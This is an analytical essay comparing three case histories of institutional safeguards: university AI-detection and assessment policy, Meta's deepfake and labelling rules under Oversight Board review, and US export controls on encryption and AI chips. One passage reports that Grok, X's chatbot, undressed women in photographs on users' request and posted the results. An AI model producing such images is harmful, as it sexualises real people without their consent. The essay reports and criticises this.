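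The pause did not satisfy everyone, because Turnitin still planned to return to the change in a year. The University of Southampton is leaving Turnitin to protect students' data and intellectual property, according to its *Turnitin* page. Courses that began on or after 14 September 2026 may not use the software, and the contract will lapse at the end of the academic year. Newcastle University in England and the University of Westminster have also decided not to renew, according to Times Higher Education's *More universities end Turnitin contracts as concerns mount* (2026). On 23 November, Times Higher Education's *UCL rethinks Turnitin use amid AI training concerns* (2026) reported that University College London (UCL) would stop using Feedback Studio for submission and marking during the academic year, for the same reason.

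Universities had bought Turnitin to catch cheating, but Southampton replaced it because of a privacy concern. The university's page for staff does not mention false positives. Southampton now uses SafeAssign, another text-matching tool, and its AI policy still warned of disciplinary action when Illingworth collected it in February 2026. This change, an adjustment in the theory's terms, shows that a safeguard can lose support under one framing while the framing that justified it stays intact.

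The departures also count against a simple story of lock-in. Under Arthur's model, a product with a 98 per cent share and a growing store of essays should be very hard to leave, yet these universities decided to leave within about four months of the dispute. It probably helped that they had an alternative. The University of Westminster was already running both Turnitin and the submission system built into its Blackboard teaching platform, and it gives this duplication as one reason for dropping Turnitin. Switching still takes time. Westminster's contract runs to 31 July 2027, but it will stop taking new work through Turnitin after the first semester so that it can archive what students have submitted.

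In *Turnitin’s licence pause gives SUs a year to ask questions*, Sivarajah and Dickinson (2026) want students' unions to use the delay to press for a review of what the software costs, how good its evidence is, and who owns students' work. Such a review would consider the framings together. The dispute alone may only move contracts from one supplier to another.

### Whether an essay still measures learning

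A different description of the problem was available as early as November 2023, a year after ChatGPT appeared, when Australia's regulator published *Assessment reform for the age of artificial intelligence*, a report it had commissioned from assessment experts (Lodge, Howard and colleagues, 2023). They thought it "almost impossible" to detect AI use reliably, and they rejected blanket bans as too simple because AI had also exposed existing weaknesses in assessment.

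Their remedy was to secure a few important points in a degree instead of every task. In one of their examples, a computer science department chooses to secure the final project. Academics go through the code with students during the project, and the department makes time for this by dropping an exam from a first-year course. In another, a science faculty finds that its first two years are full of exams and its third year, which is supposed to certify what students can do, has none. It moves some exams to the third year and ends up with fewer in total.

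*Talk is cheap* (Corbin, Dawson and Liu, 2025) distinguishes changing the rules from changing the task. A rule tells students what they may do with AI, such as using it for ideas but not for drafting. It works only if students obey it or someone can check. Changing the task alters what students are able to do, as when a lecturer replaces part of an essay with a conversation about it. Most universities have concentrated on rules. Nearly all Australian universities require students to acknowledge AI use, which depends on students telling the truth. Detectors are a way to enforce such a rule, but if detection is unreliable, the rule depends on trust again.

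The regulator, TEQSA, built its 2025 guide on this distinction. It argued that allowing any AI use in an unsupervised task usually means allowing it for the whole task. That leaves three kinds of task: those that allow AI, those where AI makes no difference to what students must show, and those that are supervised. In the memo that cancelled Washington State's detector, Davis recommended the University of Sydney's two-lane approach, which is similar to Bath's.

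TEQSA acknowledged that each approach has drawbacks. If every subject has its own secure task, lecturers can start quickly and keep their independence, but a degree with 24 subjects needs at least 24 secure tasks, and each has to work. Planning assessment across the whole degree eventually requires fewer secure tasks, but it takes a lot of coordination and may provoke academics who want control over their own courses. Universities can combine the two, but the resulting system is harder to explain to students. Fully online degrees are a problem under any plan. The regulator also warned against falling back on timed exams just because they are familiar, since they can be unfair to some students and test a narrower range of abilities.

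The effort needed to replace the old approach is the best evidence in this case that something holds it in place. Washington State saved money by switching off the AI score, but building a replacement will take staff time in every department, and Davis could only ask instructors to do the "hard work" of redesign. Washington State could therefore drop the detector without adopting the other framing.

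England's regulator, the Office for Students, reached a similar diagnosis three years after Australia's experts. Between June and September 2026, it and Advance HE, a charity that supports university teaching, spoke to over 300 students and staff from more than 120 institutions. Fleming and Harrison-Graves report that people can frequently use AI to complete unsupervised assessments to a high standard without the knowledge being tested, and that detectors do not identify AI use consistently. They recommend secure assessment, which they say is often the most effective response. The research used roundtables, interviews and an online survey, so it describes what people in universities see but does not measure how often it happens.

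The Office for Students' *Artificial intelligence in higher education* (2026) reports that the participants also wanted to know how the regulator's conditions apply to AI. They had reason to ask, because official language still mixes the two framings. In a written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Higher Education*, the British government makes universities responsible for "detecting and preventing academic misconduct, including misuse of AI". A university that followed Fleming and Harrison-Graves and stopped relying on detection in open tasks might wonder whether it was still meeting that duty.

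Australia's regulator, TEQSA, has kept some of the old framing too. Future Campus' *TEQSA signals end to tolerance of AI assessment inertia* calls the 2025 guide an apparent reversal of TEQSA's approach to companies that sell essays, which it had hoped the law would put out of business. But TEQSA asks for approaches that "complement academic integrity processes", which amounts to layering new safeguards on top of old ones. Melbourne, for example, has kept its detector alongside its rules on secure assessment.

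### A faulty tool or a faulty framing

The case for detection is better than the list of withdrawals suggests. In a University of Chicago working paper, newer detectors such as Pangram do much better on long texts than earlier ones. If a tenth of Washington State's 148,547 papers were AI-written, a detector that wrongly flagged only one human-written paper in a thousand would flag about 134 honest papers in a term, compared with 1,337 at a 1 per cent rate. A board could look into 134 cases individually.

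Many staff want a check, and without one they will rely on their own suspicions. Davis cited research in which frequent AI users were better than non-users at spotting AI text, but even they could wrongly flag 4 per cent or more of human-written papers, a higher rate than Turnitin claims for its detector. If a university removes the detector but keeps the same essays and hearings, honest students could face more false accusations, although instructors with only a hunch may be slower to accuse.

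A much better detector would still leave two gaps. Jha points out that a detector estimates whether AI writing is present, not whether the student broke a rule. A high score may reflect use that the lecturer allowed and the student declared. A student can also take an essay's argument, structure and sources from a chatbot and write every sentence personally. An accurate detector would pass the essay as human-written, but the essay would be poor evidence that the student can construct an argument. In such a case the cheating framing is incomplete even if the detector works perfectly.

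The measurement framing is also incomplete. Someone who smuggles a phone into a supervised exam has cheated, and TEQSA asks universities how they know their secure tasks are not routinely compromised. Redesign reduces the number of assessments where misconduct matters, but universities would still need rules, evidence and hearings for the rest.

Most of the universities that withdrew their detectors blamed the tool, so a more accurate one would test whether they still hold the cheating framing. The University of the Witwatersrand told Mashabane that it would reconsider if sufficiently accurate detectors appeared, which is consistent with seeing accuracy as the problem. New England would have no use for a better detector, because it allows AI in open tasks and supervises the rest. If Waterloo, Cape Town and Washington State buy improved detectors in the next few years, they will have kept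 the cheating framing and only waited for a better tool.

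## Case history: content moderation and the deepfake framing

Most universities extended existing rules to cover chatbots, but in January 2020 Facebook wrote a new rule for deepfakes, the realistic fake videos, images and recordings that people make with AI. The company, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, funds an independent Oversight Board that hears appeals from Facebook and Instagram users. The Board's rulings on individual posts bind Meta, but its wider recommendations do not. The deepfake rule's history is easy to follow because the Board publishes both, along with Meta's explanations.

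### A rule for fake speeches

The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Facebook announces ban on manipulated media* (2020) reproduces Facebook's rule, under which the company would remove a video if AI had altered it in ways an average person would not notice and if it would probably mislead someone into thinking that a person had said words they never said. The rule exempted parody, satire and edits that only cut words or changed their order. It therefore covered only video, only AI alterations and only speech.

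All three limits make sense if the danger is a fake speech by a politician. Newcomb (2020), in *Facebook Deepfake Video Ban May Set Off 'Cat and Mouse' Game*, described the fear at the time that a video of someone saying something they hadn't said might start a war or swing an election. The limit to speech follows from that fear, and the limit to AI follows from the idea that people can spot a crude edit. In the *Testimony of Monika Bickert* (2020), Facebook's policy chief told a committee of the US House of Representatives that the company designed the rule for "the most sophisticated attempts to mislead people". Meta later explained the limit to video in its *Approach to Labeling AI-Generated Content and Manipulated Media*, recalling that realistic AI content was rare in 2020 and that the main concern was video.

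Facebook also wanted to avoid removing too much speech, and it already had other safeguards. Bickert told the committee that a fake nude video of a celebrity would break the nudity rules, that Facebook had removed over 5 billion fake accounts in the first nine months of 2019, and that more than 50 fact-checking partners could rate a video false, which reduced its spread. These reasons explain why the rule was narrow, but not why it was narrow in these particular ways.

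The rule would miss a video Facebook already knew about, in which someone had slowed down footage of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, so that she seemed drunk or ill. Fox Business' *Facebook wouldn't take down edited Nancy Pelosi video under new 'deepfake' rules* reports that fact-checkers eventually labelled the video false, and that Bickert thought Facebook could have sent it to them sooner. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at Berkeley whose lab had worked with Facebook, called the new rule too "narrowly construed", according to the Counter Extremism Project's *Facebook bans deepfakes, but new policy may not cover controversial Pelosi video* (2020). The rule's limits stayed in place for four years.

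### The looped Biden clip

In May 2023 a Facebook user posted a seven-second clip of President Joe Biden. In the original footage, Biden placed an "I Voted" sticker above his adult granddaughter's chest, where she had asked him to put it, and kissed her on the cheek. Someone had looped the moment of contact to make it look like inappropriate touching, and the caption called Biden a "sick pedophile". When another user reported the post as hate speech, Meta closed the report without a review. On appeal, a human reviewer left the post up.

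The Oversight Board agreed in February 2024 that Meta's rule did not cover the clip. The rule applied only to AI-made videos of people saying things they had not said. The clip was made without AI and showed Biden doing something he had not done. The edit was also obvious. But the Board called the rule incoherent and "inappropriately focused on how content has been created". It wanted Meta to define the harms it was trying to prevent, such as interference with elections. Experts had told the Board that edits made without AI are common and can be just as misleading.

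Michael McConnell, one of the Board's co-chairs, was most worried that the rule left out audio, which he called "one of the most potent forms of electoral disinformation". This omission is a more serious problem for the original framing than the Biden clip, because Facebook had pictured the danger as a fake speech on video, and its rule did not cover the same speech faked in audio.

The Board recommended that Meta extend its manipulated media policy to audio and faked actions, regardless of how people made them. It also recommended that Meta label, rather than remove, manipulated media that broke no other rule. The Board picks cases that raise policy questions, so its rulings can show how a safeguard fails but not how often.

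### Labels in place of removal

Meta moved quickly. On the page *Altered Video of President Biden* (2024), it marked the recommendation on the rule's scope "Implementing in Full", and in April 2024 it announced that it would label a wider range of content. It accepted that its approach had been too narrow. Changing a rule's wording takes little work, and this change also let the company remove less content.

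Meta's first label read "Made with AI". According to PhoneArena, photographers found it on pictures they had only retouched. A photographer who removes a speck of dust with an AI tool has used AI but deceived nobody. Meta admitted that the label did not match what people expected and changed it to "AI info".

The Oversight Board's decision *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* (2026) gives the fullest public description of the system that resulted.

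| Label | Condition | How a post gets it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Info | Signs that AI made the content | Software reads data embedded in still images; for video and audio, users must disclose AI use themselves |
| High Risk | Digitally created or altered, with a particularly high risk of deceiving the public on an important matter | Meta's policy staff apply it after human review |
| High Risk AI | As for High Risk, with reliable signs of AI | Meta's policy staff apply it after human review |

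None of the labels automatically reduces a post's reach, though people who try to share a labelled post may see a warning.

The High Risk label partly addresses the Board's criticism, because it depends on the danger of deception and can apply to edits made without AI. But it requires a human reviewer, and few posts reach one. Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board is fine with leaving manipulated content on Facebook* describes one example, a protest video from the Philippines with about 100,000 viewers. Meta's software flagged the video and queued it for fact-checkers, who had too many other posts to review it. The Board agreed that the video could stay up but found that it should have had a High Risk label.

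### The fake Haifa video

On 15 June 2025, two days into a 12-day war between Israel and Iran, a Facebook page posted a video of ruined buildings with the words "Live now" and the name of the Israeli city Haifa. The page had 161,000 followers and claimed to be a news source, but the person posting was in the Philippines. The video was AI-generated and showed unrealistic white birds. The post received more than 700,000 views.

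Six users reported the post a total of nine times, but Meta's software did not send it to a human reviewer. Fact-checkers received it and never rated it, although the news agency AFP had already found a very similar video to be fake. After the Board took the case, Meta defended leaving the post up without a label. It did not think the video would lead to imminent physical harm, and no outside partner had flagged it. By the time Meta's policy staff examined the video, they thought it was too late for a label to matter.

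The Board ruled in March 2026 that the post could stay up but needed a High Risk AI label. It criticised Meta's heavy reliance on users disclosing their own use of AI, since a page posing as a news outlet would not have done so. Meta could not make up for this with software, because at the time it could automatically label only still images. Even that relied on metadata that some AI tools don't attach and that users can easily remove.

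The Board had also asked Meta who was running the page. Meta investigated and disabled three accounts, one for misrepresenting its owner's identity, one because its owner already had a disabled account, and one for artificially boosting engagement. The page and its video then disappeared. Until then the page had been eligible to earn money through Facebook. The Board concluded that enforcing the rules on accounts could have prevented the harm, and that measures aimed at individual posts were "prone to a high failure rate".

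Facebook had those rules in 2020, when Bickert told Congress that they would apply to fake accounts spreading manipulated media. Meta therefore did not need a new safeguard in 2025, and switching costs do not explain why it failed to use the one it had. One possible reason is that users had reported a video, so Meta handled the case as a question about a video. Another is a lack of staff. Outside partners told the Board that Meta had become less responsive, partly because it had cut its internal teams. Closing the page earlier would have removed only one popular copy, since similar videos were circulating on TikTok, Instagram and X.

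### Labels by origin and the old framing

In 2024 the Board objected to rules that depend on how content is made, but five of its seven recommendations in the later Haifa case concern how content is made. It asked for a separate standard for AI-generated content, published penalties for failing to disclose AI use, better detection of AI, watermarks on the output of Meta's AI tools, and wider use of Content Credentials. Content Credentials are records of a file's origin and edits that follow a standard from an industry group called C2PA. Meta sits on the group's steering committee, but one study found credentials and proper labels on only some of the images and videos made by Meta's AI tools.

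The Board wanted a separate standard because much AI content deceives nobody, and a label can simply tell people where a picture came from. If the labelling rules sit inside the rules on misinformation, readers may confuse the two purposes, as with the British universities that put their AI guidance in their misconduct rules. Records of origin can also help people trust genuine footage, which some viewers now dismiss as fake.

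Meta replied on 8 May 2026. In *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content*, Khaled Mansour, a co-chair of the Board, reports that the company declined to create the separate standard. He says it described one recommendation as already part of its work and three as partly implemented. It was still assessing whether the other two, more frequent High Risk labels and a clear explanation of the penalties for not disclosing AI use, were feasible. Mansour adds that a few earlier recommendations have been under such assessment for more than two years.

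Labelling by origin kept part of the 2020 framing. Meta's policy now covered pictures and sound and no longer removed content just for being a deepfake, but the main label still depended on whether AI had made the content. As a result, Meta labelled honest photographers' work and missed a fake war report. Saving labour is at least as good an explanation as habit, though. A computer can read metadata in a fraction of a second, whereas a person who knows the context has to judge whether a video will deceive people on an important matter.

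Even supporters of wider labelling acknowledge the technical problem. In a comment to the Board, the European Fact-Checking Standards Network argued that labels should apply whenever there is a reasonable risk of misleading many people (EFCSN, 2026). It also wrote that it knew of no technology that could reliably detect and label AI content, and that C2PA's metadata could not yet do so.

### Fake speeches after the correction

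The network's comment was about a video that appeared to show the Hungarian politician Péter Magyar in a rage. Meta's *AI-Generated Video of Hungarian Politician* (2026) explains that the company did not label the video because it seemed intended as comedy and so was unlikely to deceive the public. The fact-checkers replied that a label does not spoil a joke. They also linked the man who posted the video to a network of influencers who support the rival Fidesz party, and asked the Board to consider whether Meta's rules on paid content applied, which was again a question about who was behind the post.

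A Scottish case came closer to the danger Facebook had imagined in 2020. In November 2025 a user posted a video in which a Labour councillor appeared to welcome refugees "even if they rape our women". The councillor, who had never said this, reported the video, but nobody at Meta reviewed the report or her appeal. Meta later gave its reasons in *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* (2026). It said that its protection against unwanted manipulated images did not cover adult public figures, that the video accused only some refugees of crimes, and that this was again an attempt at comedy that needed no label.

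On 17 September 2026 the Oversight Board ordered Meta to remove the video as hate speech against refugees. According to the Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (2026), a majority thought that, without the hate speech, the video should have stayed up with a High Risk AI label. One minority preferred the milder AI Info label. Another would have removed the video as misinformation, partly because Meta applies so few labels in practice.

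Under the 2020 rule, Meta could have removed this video for showing the councillor saying something she never said. It would first have had to decide that the video was not satire and that an average viewer would not notice the slight mismatch between her face and the sound. When Meta widened this rule, which had been too narrow, it also gave up removal, the one sanction that suited the original case.

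The same day, the Board also ordered Meta to remove an AI video that mocked a young Muslim campaigner. It called the company's deepfake rules "consistently and fundamentally inadequate" (Constantin, 2026, *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate*) and made nine recommendations across the two cases. Pamela San Martin, another co-chair, described a growing use of deepfakes to harass women and drive them out of public debate. By that account, the main victim is the woman in the video, even if no viewer believes the video is real.

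### Most deepfakes were sexual

Early counts of deepfakes point to the same victims. Sophos' *Facebook bans deepfakes but not cheapfakes or shallowfakes* cites the detection company Deeptrace, which found that 96 per cent of deepfake videos online in the first half of 2019 were pornography made without the subject's consent. In 2023, Security Hero put the share of pornography at 98 per cent and found that 99 per cent of the videos targeted women. Both companies work in online security and had some interest in drawing attention to deepfakes, and they counted videos rather than views. But even with a large error in the counts, the great majority of deepfakes would still be sexual videos. Facebook's rule for fake speeches therefore covered at most a small fraction of the deepfakes that existed when it was written.

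Facebook said its ban on nudity already covered sexual deepfakes, which was true of the most explicit videos. But a nudity rule depends on how much of the body is visible, so it can miss videos that harm a woman because she didn't consent to them.

The Oversight Board's June 2026 decision *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video* shows the difference. In September 2025 an Instagram user posted an eight-second video, apparently made with AI, of a woman adjusting a tight dress, with her underwear visible in a few frames. A friend of hers complained that it impersonated her without her consent and that she had already closed her account. Meta's staff did not look at it until the Board intervened, and then they left the video up but restricted it to adults.

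Meta bans intimate images shared without consent, including AI-generated ones. But it wanted a sign that consent was missing, such as a vengeful caption, a police or media report, or a complaint from the woman shown. It told the Board that a complaint from her would have been enough to remove the video. Without one, it had no indication that she was a real person. Meta does not rely on reports from friends because it cannot check whether they speak for the person shown, and false reports could lead it to remove images that consenting adults had shared.

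The Board ordered Meta to remove the video. It argued that Meta should treat any AI impersonation of a real person in a sexual setting as non-consensual by default. It also recommended letting users name trusted friends or relatives to report on their behalf, which would address part of Meta's objection, and creating a separate reporting category for sexual impersonation. Only residents of Texas and Florida had a form that listed deepfake intimate images, according to Engadget's *The Oversight Board says Meta needs to do more*.

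Some of the old wording also remained. In 2024 the Oversight Board ruled on explicit AI images of two public figures, one American and one Indian, and asked Meta to reword its ban on "derogatory sexualized photoshop" to refer to consent and to manipulated media in general. It had to repeat the request in 2026. The phrase would be easy to change, so its continued use suggests inattention or disagreement more than lock-in.

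### From removing images to restricting tools

Lawmakers did not all share Facebook's first framing. From the start, some governments treated deepfakes as sexual abuse and others as a threat to elections. In 2019 Virginia extended its law against sharing intimate images without consent to cover fakes. Texas made it a crime to publish a deepfake video close to an election in order to influence the result. California passed one law for each problem.

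The main American law on sexual deepfakes is the Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025. It criminalizes publishing, or threatening to publish, intimate images without consent, and explicitly includes AI-generated ones. Platforms must remove such images within 48 hours of being notified, and had a year to set up a removal process. Britain has adopted the same 48-hour limit, and India allows 24 hours.

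This approach centres on consent, but it still depends on a definition of an intimate image. The American Act borrows its definition from an earlier federal law, based on uncovered body parts and sexual acts, which would probably exclude the Instagram video of the woman in the dress. The deadline for removal also starts only after a complaint, so the person in the image, or someone acting for them, has to find it first.

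In early 2026 a scandal over Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, drew attention to the tools that make deepfakes. Users were asking Grok to undress women in photographs, and it posted the results publicly. X first limited image generation to paying users and then blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing. A duty to remove images after a complaint suits a platform that hosts other people's images, but it does much less when the platform's own software can produce a new image for anyone who asks.

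In February 2026, 61 data protection and privacy authorities jointly warned about image and video generators built into social media. By June the European Union had agreed to prohibit AI systems that generate sexually explicit images of people without their consent. Britain, India and the United States had given platforms deadlines for removing images, whereas the EU ban applies to the systems that generate them. The Oversight Board also called on AI developers to design safeguards into their systems.

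This is a reframing because it changes who has to act and when. X could make its change within weeks because it controlled both the chatbot and the network. Such a ban will be harder to enforce against people who run image generators on their own computers, and the 48-hour rule will still matter for their victims.

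## Case history: export controls on encryption and AI chips

Universities and Meta could change their own AI rules within months. Export controls are harder to change because they depend on statutes, licensing offices and long lists of controlled goods. The United States classed encryption as a weapon and restricted its export. It relaxed the rules between 1996 and 2000, but some websites were still vulnerable in 2015 because their software supported the weak encryption that the rules had required for export. US controls on AI chips date from 2022, and officials have already revised them several times.

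### Encryption as a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. After the Second World War nearly all its buyers were governments and armed forces, and the State Department treated it as a munition. Diffie and Landau (2005), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, find this unsurprising for the time, but they think encryption kept the label long after banks and computer companies had come to need it. (Diffie helped to invent the type of encryption that protects internet shopping.)

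Munitions exporters needed a separate licence for each customer and had to name the final buyer, which companies selling through resellers often could not do. These rules applied even when the buyer could get the same product from another country.

Officials tried to separate military from civilian encryption by strength. The strength of a well-designed system depends on the length of its key, measured in bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try, so there are 2⁴⁰ possible 40-bit keys, about 1.1 trillion, and 65,536 times as many 56-bit keys. In 1992 the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, agreed with the software company RSA Data Security and the Commerce Department to speed up approval for products with keys of up to 40 bits. A personal computer of the time could break a 40-bit key in about a month.

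The strength of an encryption system turned out to be a poor guide to how it would be used. Diffie and Landau point out that a system good enough to protect a billion-dollar bank transfer is also good enough to protect a top-secret message.

The rule also weakened security inside the United States, because a typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad and a separate, stronger version for the home market was expensive to make. Diffie and Landau believe that officials came to value this effect at least as much as the effect on foreign buyers. The Department of Commerce argued that the spread of encryption would make it harder for the government to obtain vital information, which framed the danger as the government losing its ability to read other people's messages.

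### From munition to retail product

In the summer of 1996 a panel of the National Research Council, which advises the US government, concluded that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm. Thirteen of its 16 members had security clearances, so they had considered the intelligence agencies' case. The panel recommended looser export rules, but the Clinton administration did not adopt its conclusion.

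That November President Clinton moved encryption products, except those made for military purposes, from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's list of goods with both civilian and military uses (White House, 1996). The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* notes that many of the old conditions carried over. The safeguards should have changed if the office in charge determines them, but the State Department's licensing staff had moved to Commerce too. Officials could still ignore whether foreign companies sold the same thing. A company could export 56-bit products for two years only if it promised to develop "key recovery", a way for the authorities to obtain the key.

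The administration dropped that promise in 1998 and allowed 56-bit exports generally, but by then customers expected 128 bits. The rules of January 2000 largely replaced key length with tests of whether a product was an ordinary retail item and whether the buyer was a government. Later that year officials removed most of the remaining controls on exports to 23 countries, including the members of the European Union.

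The administration therefore kept the old test for more than three years after the panel reported. This resembles lock-in, but intelligence agencies had reason to keep the test even if replacing it would have been easy, because they still benefited from weak encryption abroad, while software companies and their customers were harmed by it. Diffie and Landau attribute the eventual change mainly to the internet, which created a huge demand for encryption, and to open-source software, which volunteers around the world could alter without any company's permission. They also mention a bill in Congress, European anger at American spying, and Vice President Gore's need for Silicon Valley's support in his presidential campaign.

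### Weak keys in 2015

To meet the 1990s rules, programmers had given web browsers and servers a second, weaker set of "export-grade" encryption methods. These used 512-bit public keys, which are much weaker than their length suggests because a public key must be far longer than an ordinary key to give the same protection. After 2000, many programs kept these methods to stay compatible with old software, which seemed safe because modern browsers did not request them.

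In 2015 researchers published two attacks that exploited leftover support for export-grade encryption. In both, an attacker on the network between a browser and a website alters the browser's opening request so that the server offers an export-grade key. The browser accepts it, and the attacker breaks the key and reads the traffic. The first, FREAK, relied on bugs in browsers. The second, Logjam, relied on a flaw in the protocol itself. The server signed its key but not the name of the method it was using, so the browser could not tell that the attacker had switched it. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, by Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, reports that a week of preparation for one commonly used prime number let an attacker break each later connection that used it in about a minute. Of the vulnerable popular sites, 82 per cent used that prime.

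Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) scanned the internet every day after the announcement of FREAK, and the Logjam team ran similar scans.

| Servers accepting export-grade keys | FREAK, 3 March 2015 | FREAK, about 10 March | Logjam, March 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure sites among the top million domains | 9.6% | 8.5% | 8.4% |
| Servers with certificates that browsers trust | 36.7% | 6.5% | 3.4% or 4.9% |
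| All secure web servers | 26.3% | 11.8% | Not given |

The Logjam paper contains both figures for trusted servers. The exposed sites included the NSA's own, according to the technology news site LWN.

Apache, a widely used web server program, was the main source of the weakness that Logjam exploited. Its developers added the weak prime in 2005, five years after the government lifted its export limits on key length. A decade later, some 564,000 servers with trusted certificates were using that prime.

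The share of trusted servers open to FREAK fell by more than four-fifths in about a week, so most of the operators could easily remove the old methods once they had a reason. The difficulty of removing them cannot explain why they had stayed for 15 years. Many operators probably did not know the methods were still there, so they were not locked in. The most popular sites were slower to change, and the scans do not show why.

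### The training picture behind the chip rules

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers both the encryption rules and the newer controls on AI chips. In October 2022 it restricted the sale of advanced chips to China. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) describes a military danger, in which China uses the chips, and supercomputers built from them, to design nuclear weapons, plan operations and run mass surveillance.

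The Bureau could not see what a buyer would do with a chip, so it defined the danger by two measurements. A chip needed a licence if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more and had a processing score of at least 4,800.

Together, these tests describe hardware for training large AI models. Developers divide a training run among thousands of chips. Each chip calculates adjustments to the model and must share them with the others before the next step. If the links are slow, fast chips spend much of their time waiting. A fast chip with slow links therefore seemed much less dangerous, and the Bureau left it uncontrolled.

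### Calculating a chip's score

The score is how many trillion operations a chip can perform per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The Bureau has called it total processing performance since 2023. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers scores 300 × 16 = 4,800, as does one that performs 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. If a chip scores differently at different bit lengths, the highest score counts.

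Manufacturers often advertise "sparse" speeds, which assume that the chip can skip many calculations involving zeros. The rule uses the dense speed, with nothing skipped. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, gives these figures in its data sheets:

- The A100 performs 312 trillion dense 16-bit operations a second, so it scores 312 × 16 = 4,992.
- The H100 has an advertised sparse speed of 1,979 trillion. The dense speed is half that, so it scores 989.5 × 16 = 15,832.
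- The H20 performs 148 trillion dense operations a second, so it scores 148 × 16 = 2,368.

The A100 was only 4 per cent over the limit, which suggests that the Bureau chose the number with that chip in mind.

The table includes three other Nvidia chips and two further measurements that became important later. Performance density is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Memory bandwidth is how fast the chip can read from its own memory.

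| Chip | Score | Performance density | Link speed (gigabytes a second) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | 2.0 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | 2.0 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 3.35 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 400 | 3.35 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4.0 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 4.8 |

### Chips built to fit the limits

Within weeks of the 2022 rule, Nvidia had a version of the A100 for China, the A800, and it later added the H800, a version of the H100. Nvidia kept the chips' processing scores but cut their link speed to 400 gigabytes a second, which put both outside the rule. The slower links made training less convenient but did not prevent it. The Chinese company DeepSeek later trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, according to its December 2024 technical report.

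The Bureau had refused to phase in the 2022 rule. It later explained in reply to public comments that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile chipmaking equipment and supercomputer parts. But the gap in the rule's link-speed test let them buy A800s and H800s for about a year.

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security announced in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) that it was dropping the link test, so any data-centre chip scoring 4,800 or more would need a licence. It added limits on performance density to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones, a workaround that the law firm Baker McKenzie describes. It also created a lower tier of chips, whose sellers had to notify the Bureau and wait up to 25 days for an answer. According to Export Compliance Daily, a trade publication, the Bureau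 wanted to cover chips that fell below the 2022 limits but were still useful for training AI with military applications.

Another law firm's summary, *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*, gives the lower tier's limits as a score of 2,400 and a density of 3.2. A data-centre chip below both limits avoided both tiers. The H20 scores 2,368, so it needed at least 2,368 / 3.2 = 740 square millimetres of silicon to meet the density limit. The H100 is only a tenth larger and scores almost seven times as high, so the density limit made Nvidia use a lot of expensive silicon for little processing.

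Nvidia still sold the H20, which scored 32 points below the performance limit. Because the newer rule had dropped the limit on link speed, Nvidia could give the H20 the same link speed as the H100. Neither rule restricted memory bandwidth, and the H20 had about a fifth more than the H100.

Memory matters most when people use a finished model, because a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory to produce each word or part of a word. For a model with 70 billion parameters of 8 bits each, or 70 gigabytes, the H20 takes 17.5 milliseconds per reading and the H100 takes 20.9. For a single user, the H20 can therefore produce at most 57 words or parts of words a second, and the H100 at most 48. When a chip serves many users at once, one reading serves all of them and processing speed matters more, so the H20 is not better at everything. But for producing text for a single user, it was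 far more capable than one would expect from its score.

The flaw was in the framing as well as the numbers. The 2022 rule had warned of faster military decisions and mass surveillance, which armies and police forces carry out by running trained models. Yet the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) still asked the public how to identify chips that would raise no concerns about "training large-scale AI systems".

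### The diffusion rule and the H20 and H200 reversals

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, days before leaving office. The rule sorted countries into three groups and limited how many advanced chips most of them could buy. It also put the weights (the numbers that training produces) of the most powerful closed models on the control list, using a threshold for training computation like those in some AI laws. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, before most of it took effect.

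In April 2025 Nvidia told investors that the US government now required a licence to sell the H20, or any chip matching its memory bandwidth or link speed, to China. The government's stated reason was that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia expected charges of up to $5.5 billion for stock and orders it could no longer use.

Three months later the company said it would get its licences after all, and in August 2025 it agreed to give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from selling the H20 in China. In December President Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell the H200 there, for a 25 per cent share. In January 2026 the Bureau wrote the new policy into its rules, agreeing to consider applications case by case for chips that scored under 21,000 and had less than 6.5 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth. Within nine months the government had gone from stopping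 sales of the H20 to accepting applications for the H200, which has almost seven times the score.

In a television interview in July 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the United States should sell China enough chips for its developers to become addicted to American technology. On this view, the danger is that Chinese companies will learn to do without Nvidia.

| Date | Change | Type | Why |
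|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Fast approval for 40-bit keys | Adjustment | Encryption was still a munition |
| 1996 | Transfer to the Commerce Department | Reframing, mostly on paper | A new legal category, but the same staff and key-length test |
| 1998 | General approval for 56-bit keys | Adjustment | Strength was still the test |
| 2000 | End of the key-length test for most products | Reframing | Encryption became an ordinary product unless a government was buying |
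| October 2023 | New chip thresholds | Adjustment | The concern was still training |
| January 2025 | Diffusion rule, later withdrawn | Partial reframing | The concern widened from China to where in the world AI computing is located |
| April 2025 | Licences for the H20 | Adjustment | Memory now counted, but the stated danger was still a supercomputer |
| July 2025 to January 2026 | Sales of the H20 and then the H200 | Reframing | Chips became a source of revenue and influence |

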